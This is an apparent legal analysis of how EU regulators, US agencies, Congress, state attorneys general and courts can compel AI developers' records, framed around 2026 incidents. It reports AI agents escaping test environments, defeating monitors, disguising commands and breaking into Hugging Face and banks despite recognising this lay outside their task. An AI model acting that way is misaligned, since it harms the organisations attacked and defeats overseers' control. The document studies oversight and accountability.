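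Commission officials have differed on whether the rules apply during testing. Virkkunen has said that they cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48. An unnamed official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Virkkunen's interpretation would allow the Commission to examine how a company planned a test, while under the unnamed official's it would have to wait for a model to escape, and even then the company could dispute whether the Commission may look at what happened beforehand.

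The life-cycle view has more support in the text. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. Article 92 lets the AI Office discuss internal testing with a provider before requesting access to the model. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission placed the start of a model's life cycle at its main training run, long before release. Signatories of the Code, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also agreed to assess risks throughout the life cycle. But neither guidelines nor a voluntary code can extend a law that Parliament and the member states adopted, so a court would go back to Article 2.

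The Act's wording gives the escape argument less support. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents acted in the real world when they broke into Hugging Face, but nobody intended them to do that. OpenAI also did not put a model on the market when its agents escaped, even if the escape affected the market, because the Act uses that phrase for supplying a model commercially.

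The Commission may still be able to demand the records of an internal test that the exclusion covers. Article 2 excludes the activity from the Act's duties, but Article 91 covers information necessary to assess compliance with duties that do apply. If a company tests a model in March and releases it in June, the March results are part of the documentation that Article 53 requires, even though the company had no duty under the Act to run that test safely. Otherwise a provider could withhold nearly all the evidence for its risk assessment, because most of it dates from before release.

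The records of a model that a company never releases are the hardest for the Commission to obtain. OpenAI could argue that its internal research model is not a general-purpose AI model under the Act, so it had no duties regarding that model and the Commission has no compliance to assess. The Commission's best reply would concern the models OpenAI sells in Europe. OpenAI had seen agents defeat its test environment and monitors, and if it relied on the same protections for those models, the incident's records are evidence of whether it assessed their risks properly. The Commission has a more direct argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model in the attack, if OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market by July.

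The reply would justify asking for the transcripts that show how the agents escaped, but not for every experiment OpenAI ran on the internal model. A preamble to the Act also suggests that the Act's duties should not apply to models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The same preamble adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so each side can cite it.

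Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This narrower case would still depend on the life-cycle view, but not on whether an escape brings an excluded test back under the Act.

### What competition cases may contribute

No court has yet interpreted Article 91, but companies have contested the Commission's requests in competition cases for decades. Competition rules also require a request to be "necessary". The courts ask whether the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it made the request, that the information would help it determine whether the suspected violation took place. This test is generous to the Commission, which does not have to show that a document will prove anything.

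In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled a Commission request for information because the Commission had not explained its purpose clearly. The Commission suspected cement companies of restricting competition and had sent HeidelbergCement an extremely long and detailed questionnaire, but its description of the suspected violations was brief, vague and generic. As a result, neither the company nor a judge could tell whether the questions were necessary. The Court considered the poor explanation especially hard to excuse because the Commission had begun its inspections more than two years earlier and already held a good deal of information.

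The principle should carry over, since the EU treaties require reasons for all formal legal acts and Article 91(4) requires every request to state its purpose. But Article 91 refers to assessing compliance and does not mention a suspected violation, so the Commission could probably send a first questionnaire about security to ten providers without suspecting any of them. It would have less excuse to be vague in the later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, because it already had their voluntary documents and knew which incidents it was investigating. At that stage, a request for the transcripts, alerts and staff messages about a named incident would be much safer than one for "all records relating to model safety".

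*Orkem v Commission* (1989) concerns self-incrimination. The Commission had ordered Orkem, a French chemical company, to answer questions about a suspected cartel. The Court held that a company must provide facts and existing documents even when they help prove a case against it, but that the Commission may not force it to give answers that would amount to admitting the violation. The Court upheld questions about who had attended which meetings, and struck out others that would have made Orkem describe the purpose of the suspected price-fixing.

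Orkem's protection follows from the rights of the defence, so it very likely applies to AI companies facing fines, but it would cover few internal safety records. The Commission could ask which agents left the test environment, on what dates, and who saw the alerts. It could not demand that OpenAI explain why its safeguards fell short of Article 55, because answering would concede that they did. OpenAI could not rely on Orkem to withhold the transcripts, release memo and messages, because they existed before the request. It is less clear whether Orkem would protect a newly written analysis of the incident. If Article 55 already requires OpenAI to document the incident's causes, it may have to produce something close to a confession.

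The most useful comparison for large electronic collections is *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (T-451/20), which the General Court, the EU's lower court, decided in 2023. While investigating Facebook's use of data, the Commission had ordered Meta to search employees' files for a long list of terms and hand over the matching documents. The terms included everyday phrases such as "big question" and "not good for us". Meta argued that these would bring in huge numbers of irrelevant documents, some about employees' health and families.

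The General Court dismissed the case. It accepted that the Commission could use search terms it reasonably expected to find relevant material, even if they also caught much that was irrelevant. It examined only the terms that Meta had criticised specifically, so a company that objects only to the length of a list is unlikely to succeed. Meta appealed to the Court of Justice, so the General Court's judgment may not settle the law on search terms.

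Meta obtained protections only on privacy, and these came from an interim order by the General Court's president in 2020 rather than the final judgment. After the order, the Commission set up a virtual data room for documents containing sensitive personal information. A small number of officials could examine them there with Meta's lawyers present, and only relevant documents would go into the Commission's file. The General Court later relied on this arrangement when it found the intrusion on privacy proportionate.

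A similar room would suit staff messages at an AI company, and users' conversations even better. If the Commission needs the conversations themselves, perhaps to see whether staff ignored a user's plans for an attack, a few officials could read the relevant ones there without taking the whole collection to Brussels.

Search terms will work less well on agents' transcripts. The agents in the Hugging Face incident sometimes made one command look like another, so a search for a suspicious command would miss those cases. The outside investigators got a fuller set of transcripts by asking for those of every agent that had used the main message board. The Commission could likewise define a request by the system the agents used and the dates, and explain why it expects the material to show whether OpenAI had assessed the risk of an escape. It would probably receive more irrelevant text than a good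 list of search terms would produce in an ordinary company, and a court would have to decide whether the nature of the records justified that.

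## What US agencies and Congress may demand

US agencies have no powers over frontier models comparable to the European Commission's, so they investigate developers under more general laws. The FTC, for example, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer could violate that ban by advertising safeguards that its own tests had shown to be weak, or by causing consumers substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid.

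### How the FTC gets records before a lawsuit

When the FTC investigates a possible violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers or testimony under oath. It must state what conduct it is investigating and which law may apply. The power to take testimony gives the FTC an advantage over the European Commission, which has no express power to interview a model provider's staff.

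Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the agency order companies to report on their business and practices, even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. The FTC mostly uses these orders to study an industry. *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups* (O'Brien, 2024) describes one such study, for which the agency ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to give it information about their investments and partnerships. A company answers a 6(b) order largely by writing a report, so a civil investigative demand is better suited to getting transcripts or a release memo.

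Before the FTC sends a civil investigative demand, its commissioners approve a resolution describing the investigation. After the company receives the demand, its lawyers must meet FTC staff, normally within 14 days. The two sides might agree on a later deadline, a sample instead of a full set of records, or a list of employees whose email the company will search.

If the company and FTC staff can't agree, the company can petition the FTC to narrow or quash the demand. It must do so within 20 days of receiving the demand, or by the deadline for answering it if that is sooner, though FTC officials can extend this period. The commissioners, whose own agency issued the demand, rule on the petition. Petitions and rulings are public, apart from confidential details, which gives a company that wants to keep an investigation quiet another reason to reach an agreement with the staff.

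If a developer still refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Refusal doesn't bring an automatic fine, and the developer risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the court's order. The developer therefore gets a hearing before an independent judge, but the judge applies a test that strongly favours the agency.

### What a judge asks before enforcing a demand

In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court ruled that a federal official could demand records from newspaper publishers to find out whether they were obeying the national wage law. The publishers argued that he first had to show that the law covered them, but the Court held that he could use the records to answer that question. He also did not need probable cause, the reasonable grounds for suspicion that police need for a search warrant.

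The usual test for whether a judge should enforce an agency's demand for information comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950). The FTC had obtained an order against certain trade practices of salt producers, and later demanded detailed reports to check their compliance. A judge should enforce such a demand if it is within the agency's authority, seeks information reasonably relevant to the inquiry, and is "not too indefinite" (quoted in Punch and Jurists, *U.S. v. Morton Salt Co*).

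The company can also object that a demand is too burdensome. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), which concerned gas producers' records of their reserves, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. said that a company must expect some burden. The court would not narrow a demand unless complying threatened to "unduly disrupt or seriously hinder normal operations of a business". This test is hard for a large company to meet, because a search that costs millions of dollars may barely affect its operations.

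The limits on what an agency may demand are looser than those on a private litigant because an agency investigates to learn whether anybody has broken the law. A litigant must first file a complaint that plausibly describes a violation, and a judge then weighs the value of the records against the burden of producing them. LexPlug's *United States v. Morton Salt Co* explains that the Supreme Court compared an agency to a grand jury, the panel of citizens that looks into possible crimes. A grand jury can investigate on suspicion, or just to make sure that nothing is wrong.

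In *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924), the Supreme Court refused to enforce an FTC demand for a full year of tobacco companies' correspondence with their wholesale customers. The Court said that "the ground and the demand must be reasonable", according to the text published by FindLaw. *Morton Salt* greatly weakened this objection to "fishing expeditions", but the Court still accepted that a demand could be too sweeping and too remote from the matter under investigation.

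### A quarter's transcripts, or one incident

An FTC demand for every agent transcript that a developer created between July and September is definite enough if it defines "agent," because the company can then tell which files the demand covers.

Whether all of a developer's agent transcripts are relevant depends on what the FTC is investigating. If it is investigating how agents broke into one company's network, nearly all the transcripts are irrelevant. But if the developer told customers that its agents almost never exceed their instructions, the FTC also needs the transcripts in which nothing went wrong, because it can't calculate a rate of misbehaviour from the bad cases alone.

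The developer would struggle to show an undue burden from the number of files alone, since it already stores them and can search them with its own software. The need to remove passwords and customers' personal data would be a better argument, because the developer's staff might have to check the redactions. A random sample would probably be enough to estimate the rate, and the FTC would have reason to accept one, since its staff could not read every transcript from a quarter.

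In an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, a demand for every record of the attack would easily pass the relevance test, but "every record" is ambiguous. OpenAI could limit its search to the single week in July that it gives as the dates of the incident, and leave out the earlier warnings. A literal reading would cover every email in which an employee mentioned the news. The FTC could avoid both problems by naming the systems, the period and the employees whose files OpenAI must search.

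OpenAI might also argue that an attack on another company during an internal test deceived no consumer and is outside the FTC's authority. That could be a good defence if the FTC sued, but after *Oklahoma Press* it is a weak reason to withhold the records. A similar argument about internal testing could, however, defeat some of the European Commission's requests.

### The FTC inquiry into AI developers

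The FTC opened an inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that a senior official told Reuters the inquiry covered the whole industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. Reuters called the inquiry the first official enforcement action in the United States over AI agents that had escaped control.

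The FTC chose civil investigative demands over a 6(b) study. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October and that each was more than 50 pages long. According to Curi's unnamed source, the FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. These would suit a deception case, in which investigators compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. The marketing materials also help the FTC connect an internal test to consumers. It is unclear from the reported categories whether the FTC asked for raw transcripts or would accept incident reports.

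Curi's source also said that other AI organisations would receive demands later. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) had already named METR as part of the inquiry. The FTC generally can't sue non-profits such as METR for unfair or deceptive practices, but it can demand evidence from them. METR has seen material at both companies that the companies redacted from its public reports. If METR kept notes or unredacted drafts, the FTC could ask for them, and METR's promise of confidentiality to a developer would not by itself be grounds to refuse. A developer that fears this may let evaluators read records but not keep copies.

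The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, a spokesperson confirmed (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies. Testimony can fill gaps that documents leave. If an email shows only that an executive received a warning, she can be asked under oath whether she read it before approving a release.

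By 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae. When senators asked about Google at a hearing in early December, Chris Mufarrige, who runs the agency's consumer protection work, said he couldn't discuss non-public investigations, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. The same answer would apply to Anthropic and OpenAI.

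Boursorama also reports that only two of the FTC's five commissioner seats are filled. One of the two is the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, so a petition from OpenAI or Anthropic would normally go to him and one colleague. According to Infobae, Ferguson told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. But the Hugging Face investigators found that the agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their task. Ferguson's comment doesn't make the demands unlawful, but it gives both companies a reason to prefer that a judge review them.

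### State attorneys general

State attorneys general can make similar demands under their states' consumer protection laws. The tests vary by state, but in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), California's Supreme Court adopted much the same three requirements as *Morton Salt*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI, according to Grande's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* (2026). He takes a broad view of what he may investigate, saying in a statement quoted by CBS News that developers are legally responsible for preventing cyberattacks both during testing and after release. By mid-November he had sued OpenAI, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành xâm nhập* (2026), so his office can now also request records as a litigant.

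Soha reports that Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation on 18 November into whether agents from OpenAI and other companies had broken into banks. Her office has been working with banks in the state to collect their access logs, which can show when an agent entered a bank's network and what it touched, without any help from the developer. Mayes would need the developer's records to learn what the agent was told to do or whether the developer's staff had seen a warning. A criminal investigation may allow her to seek a search warrant for those records if she can show probable cause.

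A developer that receives a state demand usually has to challenge it in that state's courts, and may have to wait until the attorney general tries to enforce it. In *Twitter v. Paxton* (2022), the federal appeals court for California and other western states refused to hear Twitter's challenge to a Texas demand because Texas had not yet gone to court to enforce it. The ruling binds federal trial courts in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

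The Supreme Court may since have made it easier to sue before an agency tries to enforce a demand. In spring 2026 it ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy centre. *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (Dreid, 2026) reported that lawyers in another case argued the decision let a federal court block a demand at that stage. The centre was almost certainly First Choice Women's Resource Centers, which had challenged a New Jersey subpoena for information about its donors. A group can lose donors as soon as they learn that the state wants their names. A developer that objects only to the cost of a search has no comparable injury, and will probably still have to wait until the agency tries to enforce its demand.

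### Demands that punish speech

The First Amendment bars an agency from using an otherwise lawful demand to punish someone for speaking. To challenge a demand on this ground, the recipient must show that its speech was protected, that the demand would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was the reason for the demand.

The leading recent example involves Media Matters for America, a left-leaning media watchdog. In 2023 it reported that Elon Musk's platform X had placed companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri then investigated the group, and federal courts blocked both investigations on First Amendment grounds, according to Sullum (2026), in *The FTC's Probe of Media Matters for America Is a Blatant Assault*. In May 2025 the FTC demanded a long list of the group's internal documents, including financial records and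 sensitive journalistic material. After Media Matters sued, the agency said it was investigating possible illegal boycotts by advertisers. Sullum criticises the investigation, but the judges who considered it were also sceptical.

In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan temporarily barred the FTC from enforcing the demand. She found that "retaliatory animus" had motivated the investigation, according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC's Politically Motivated Attack* (2025). The FTC appealed and asked the appeals court in Washington to suspend her order during the appeal. The court refused in October because the FTC had not shown it was likely to win, according to *Fight, Don't Fold*, an account by Media Matters' president in The National Memo.

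The FTC also argued that Media Matters had sued too early, because under the FTC Act judges review a demand when the agency asks a court to enforce it. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks D.C. Circuit to Affirm that Courts Can Hear Constitutional Cases* (2026) took no position on whether the FTC had retaliated, but replied that the agency might never seek enforcement. An agency could then avoid review and leave a critic under threat indefinitely.

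The appeals court heard the case in April 2026 but never decided it. On 4 May, Media Matters announced a settlement in which the FTC promised not to issue a substantially similar demand to the group again (Koenig 2026, *FTC Swears Off Media Matters' Boycott Probe, Forever*). Other recipients of FTC demands can cite the trial court's ruling as persuasive authority, but they have no final decision from the appeals court.

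A case brought by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, may produce a ruling. *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the FTC withdrew its subpoena to NewsGuard and now argues that the company has not shown irreparable harm. The D.C. Circuit questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about that harm in October, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. If withdrawing a subpoena is enough to end such a case, an agency can pressure a critic for months and then avoid a ruling.

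Anthropic might try a similar argument. It warned investors in the filing for its planned share offering that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi wrote that the demand for its executives' testimony seemed to confirm this. But Anthropic disclosed that its models broke into three organisations, which gives the FTC an obvious reason to investigate, whatever officials think of the company's opinions. OpenAI also received a demand for documents the same day. Anthropic would need evidence that the FTC treated it worse because of something it said, such as a much broader demand than OpenAI's with no difference in the incidents to explain it.

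### Congress, and the difference between a letter and a subpoena

On 9 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. He asked 16 questions and requested answers and documents by 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He asked why OpenAI had continued its tests after seeing signs of rogue activity, and about every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or outside system, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). He also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details about the main model in the attack and that the outside investigators had been unable to question the model, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face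 Security Incident* (2026).

Hawley called this an investigation, but a letter has no legal force, so OpenAI could decline to answer without penalty. Knowingly giving false information to a congressional investigation can be a crime, however. An OpenAI spokesman initially responded by pointing to the detailed report the company had already published, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

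Members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI asking for its internal incident logs by 24 August. OpenAI provided only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright. Representative Greg Casar complained that six days of supervised access for investigators chosen by OpenAI was no substitute for making the information public.

A congressional committee's subpoena is compulsory. The committee must have authority over the subject, a legitimate legislative purpose and a reason to think the records are pertinent. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress can compel evidence to help it legislate. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), it held that Congress may not expose people's affairs for the sake of exposure, and that a committee must make clear how its questions relate to the subject of its inquiry.

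Hawley could probably satisfy these requirements. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he argued at a hearing on 30 September that AI developers should face the same product liability rules as other manufacturers. Records showing whether OpenAI had ignored warnings would help senators decide whether existing rules are too weak. Senators could seek these records even if no current law covers internal tests, because Congress can write new laws. A subpoena for all transcripts from a given quarter would still be open to challenge, since senators would struggle to explain why they needed most of them to write a liability bill.

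If a company defies a subpoena, the full House or Senate can vote to refer it for criminal prosecution, though in practice executive-branch prosecutors decide whether to bring the case. The Senate can also vote to ask a federal court to order compliance. The company usually can't sue to block the subpoena, because the Supreme Court held in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) that the Constitution protects legitimate legislative inquiries from such lawsuits. A developer that suspected a committee of retaliation would therefore find it much harder than Media Matters did to get a judge to intervene early. It would normally have to refuse the subpoena and raise its objections when Congress tried to enforce it.

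Hawley's hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers, and so the power to issue subpoenas, from 3 January 2027. According to *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (MeriTalk, 2026), Senator Maggie Hassan will chair the parent committee of Hawley's subcommittee and has promised an early hearing on AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. The new committees will divide their attention between AI developers and other companies, since many of the plans that Hendrix and Jackson recorded in late November concern the chipmaker Nvidia. But with Casar's party in the majority, a House committee could subpoena the logs that its members requested from OpenAI by letter but did not get.

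## Production orders in lawsuits against AI developers

Unlike the agencies, private litigants must sue before they can seek a developer's records. But if the developer disobeys an order to produce them, the judge can make it harder for the developer to win the case. The fullest example of such orders so far comes from a dispute over ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case.

### From a request to a sanction

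In a federal lawsuit, after the two sides meet to plan the exchange of evidence, known as discovery, either can request documents and electronic data from the other under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The material must be in the other side's "possession, custody, or control", and the request must describe each item or category with reasonable particularity. Rule 34 also lets a party test or sample what it requests, a right the Illinois Act does not expressly give auditors. A plaintiff could therefore ask to run a saved model as well as read its logs.

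The recipient of a production request normally has 30 days to respond. If it objects, it must give specific reasons and state whether it is withholding anything because of them. If the lawyers cannot then negotiate an agreement, the requesting side can file a motion to compel, which asks the judge to order production. It must certify that it first tried in good faith to settle the matter. The loser usually pays the winner's costs for the motion, unless the loser's position was substantially justified.

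In many federal courts, a magistrate judge decides disputes over producing records. The losing party has 14 days to file objections with the district judge, who will change the order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. Most of the argument therefore takes place before the magistrate judge.

If a developer disobeys a production order, Rule 37 lets the judge make it pay the other side's costs, bar it from using certain evidence, treat a disputed fact as proved, decide the case against it or hold it in contempt. If a party loses electronic data it should have preserved, and the loss harms the other side, a separate part of the rule lets the judge order only what is needed to repair the harm. The judge can tell a jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable to that party only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it.

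### Relevance and proportionality under Rule 26

Rule 26(b)(1) allows discovery of any nonprivileged material that is relevant to a party's claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, even if the material would not be admissible at trial. A developer that defends itself by saying it tested its model carefully therefore makes its tests relevant.

The rule lists six factors for judging proportionality. The table shows how they might apply if a developer's agent broke into a company's network, and the company sued the developer and asked for the agent's transcripts.

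| Factor in Rule 26(b)(1) | How it might apply to the transcripts |
|---|---|
| Importance of the issues at stake | A danger to the public would favour production, even if this plaintiff lost little money |
| Amount in controversy | A $20,000 repair bill would justify a much smaller search than a claim for $200 million |
| The parties' relative access to the information | The developer holds nearly all of it, which favours the plaintiff |
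| The parties' resources | The developer can afford the search, but wealth does not justify unlimited requests |
| Importance of the discovery in resolving the issues | High if the parties dispute what the agent did, low if they dispute only the cost of repairs |
| Whether burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit | Removing passwords and personal data costs money, and a sample would cost less |

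The rule gives the factors no fixed weights, and judges have wide discretion. A party can also object that electronic data is not reasonably accessible because retrieving it would be too costly. The party must prove this, and even then the judge may order production for good cause.

### Subpoenas to auditors and evaluators

Rule 45 governs subpoenas to people and organisations outside the lawsuit. Somebody suing a developer could send one to an auditor or evaluator that has studied the developer. The recipient can object in writing within 14 days or by the deadline for producing the records, whichever comes first. The side that sent the subpoena can then ask a judge to enforce it, and the judge must protect the recipient from significant expense.

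A judge may also excuse an expert whom neither side hired from disclosing a study that no party requested and that does not describe the specific events in dispute. METR could object on this ground to a subpoena for its general research on how long AI agents can work alone. The objection would be much weaker if the lawsuit were about the Hugging Face attack and the subpoena sought METR's notes on it.

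A subpoena to an outside party covers only material that party has or controls. If a client had forbidden its Illinois auditor to keep material, a litigant could get little from the auditor beyond working papers.

### The order to stop deleting conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles. Other publishers and book authors brought similar cases, which now proceed together in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. District Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles discovery. The publishers, collectively called the News Plaintiffs in court, say the two central questions are how much of their work OpenAI used to train its models and how far the models "regurgitate" it, or repeat it to users (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The best evidence on regurgitation is ChatGPT's output logs, which record what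 users typed and what ChatGPT answered.

OpenAI was deleting some of these logs, partly because users had asked it to. In January 2025 Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether the company could set the deleted conversations apart or make them anonymous. OpenAI replied that users had chosen to delete their conversations and that privacy laws in many countries gave them the right to do so.

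On 13 May 2025, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. She noted that OpenAI still had not said whether it would preserve this data without an order, and that the volume appeared significant.

Stein kept the order in place in June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Most people who delete a conversation probably have other reasons. But the order only required OpenAI to store the data, which intrudes on users less than giving it to OpenAI's opponents in court would, and a judge can't reverse a deletion. OpenAI no longer had to save new conversations after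 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the data it had already saved.

### How 1.4 billion conversations became 20 million

OpenAI (2025) told the court that it compresses older logs, leaving only details such as the date searchable. To find every conversation that mentioned The New York Times, it would have had to decompress billions of them, so the two sides agreed to work from a sample.

On 20 May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million in June. The publishers asked Wang to order 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's figure but reserved the right to ask for more. In August they chose nearly 20 million conversations from a list of dates and similar details. The law firm Anderson Kill says the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary, deleted and ChatGPT Enterprise chats.

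Twenty million conversations may not be as many as it sounds, because the ones that mattered were rare. The publishers had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would be relevant to their requests, which comes to between 200 and 1,200 in the whole sample. A common way to choose a sample size is Cochran's formula:

n = z²p(1 − p) / e²

Here n is the sample size, p is the expected share of relevant conversations, e is the acceptable error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring the share to within a tenth of its true value requires about 6.4 million conversations if the share is 0.006% and about 38 million if it is 0.001%. The agreed sample falls between these two sizes. OpenAI had relied on another court's use of the formula when it proposed a sampling method, though it may have chosen different settings.

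The formula also assumes a random sample. If conversations that repeat news articles are more likely to be missing, a larger sample will not correct the error.

### Why OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample

OpenAI spent about two and a half months removing personal details from the sample of 20 million conversations. In October 2025 it proposed to search the conversations for the publishers' work and hand over only those that matched. The publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to order OpenAI to hand over all 20 million.

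OpenAI objected that the publishers had requested only logs related to their content, so an order for everything went beyond their request. It said that, by the publishers' own estimate, more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their work. It also said that people use ChatGPT to write intimate letters, manage money and ask about their immigration status, and that none of these users could object in court. Finally, OpenAI argued that its search was an ordinary way to find relevant records, and that the publishers had never explained why it would not work.

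News Plaintiffs (2025) called the concern for users' privacy "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample within a week, or within a week of finishing the removal of personal details. OpenAI had failed to explain why that process and the existing protective order were not enough to protect its users. Her two-page order does not go through the six factors in Rule 26, so OpenAI had reasonable grounds to complain.

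OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider, and she refused in a fuller decision. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she found that conversations without the publishers' work could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. She treated users' privacy as one factor in proportionality and thought three safeguards adequately addressed it: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of personal details, and the protective order.

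OpenAI's defence widened what the company had to produce. If it wants to tell a jury that ChatGPT rarely competes with newspapers, the publishers need to see ChatGPT's other uses to test that claim. If OpenAI had run the search itself, the publishers would also have depended on its choice of search terms and been unable to check for matches it had missed.

Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court blocked the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped phone calls. Stein found that case different because ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, and nobody disputed that OpenAI held them lawfully. He also wrote that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery, so a developer can lose even if it shows that a less burdensome one exists.

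Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the book authors the same 20 million conversations it had to give the publishers, as OpenAI (2025) noted in a later filing. A production order has to serve a claim in a lawsuit, but related lawsuits can share the records produced under it.

### The sample in Concord v. Anthropic

Wang relied partly on *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a case in California in which music publishers accuse Anthropic of copying song lyrics. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen used Cochran's formula in that case in May 2025, and in August she ordered Anthropic to give the publishers all five million records in a sample.

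OpenAI saw two important differences between the cases. Anthropic had offered to produce its whole sample, so van Keulen never had to decide whether to force an unwilling company to produce an unfiltered sample. Anthropic's sample also contained single prompts with their answers, while OpenAI's contained whole conversations, which may run to dozens of exchanges and reveal far more about the user than any single exchange.

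Both points weaken *Concord* as a precedent on privacy. The passage Wang quoted from van Keulen weakens it further, because that passage concerns the music publishers' need for "privacy and effectiveness" while they reviewed the records, not the privacy of the people who had used Anthropic's model. *Concord* better supports the narrower idea that a court can manage millions of AI records by sampling them and letting the other side see the sample in full.

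The difference between single prompt-and-answer pairs and full conversations would matter even more in a case about safety. One pair can show that a model repeated a song lyric, but a reader needs to see the exchanges in sequence to tell whether a model gradually encouraged a user to harm himself or an agent drifted away from its task.

### Redactions, missing logs and the motion for sanctions

OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. At a hearing in January, Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the period for gathering facts ended. The publishers say that even this version hides some of their names and web addresses, which makes it harder to search for their articles. The same problem could arise with an agent's transcripts,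 because a tool that removes every web address to protect users would also remove the record of any sites the agent attacked.

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations from before it introduced a filter to stop regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these conversations as recently discovered and reports that the two sides would discuss privacy safeguards at a confidential settlement conference. The publishers had reserved the right to seek more conversations after the original sample.

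On 9 July the publishers asked for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the preservation order, and that it replaced more than a million of the conversations they had chosen, because the originals were gone. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers describe each group as 5% of the sample, although the second is closer to 4%. Their expert concluded that the sample now contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up news articles online.

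The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about how burdensome it would be to produce records. In September 2024 OpenAI said it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. In May 2025 Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, swore that the company's systems could not search a large set of output logs for specific content. The publishers say his testimony in April 2026 showed that OpenAI had built such tools, and that by June 2023 it had a set of 78 million conversations with personal details already removed. Those conversations make up most of the 88 million.

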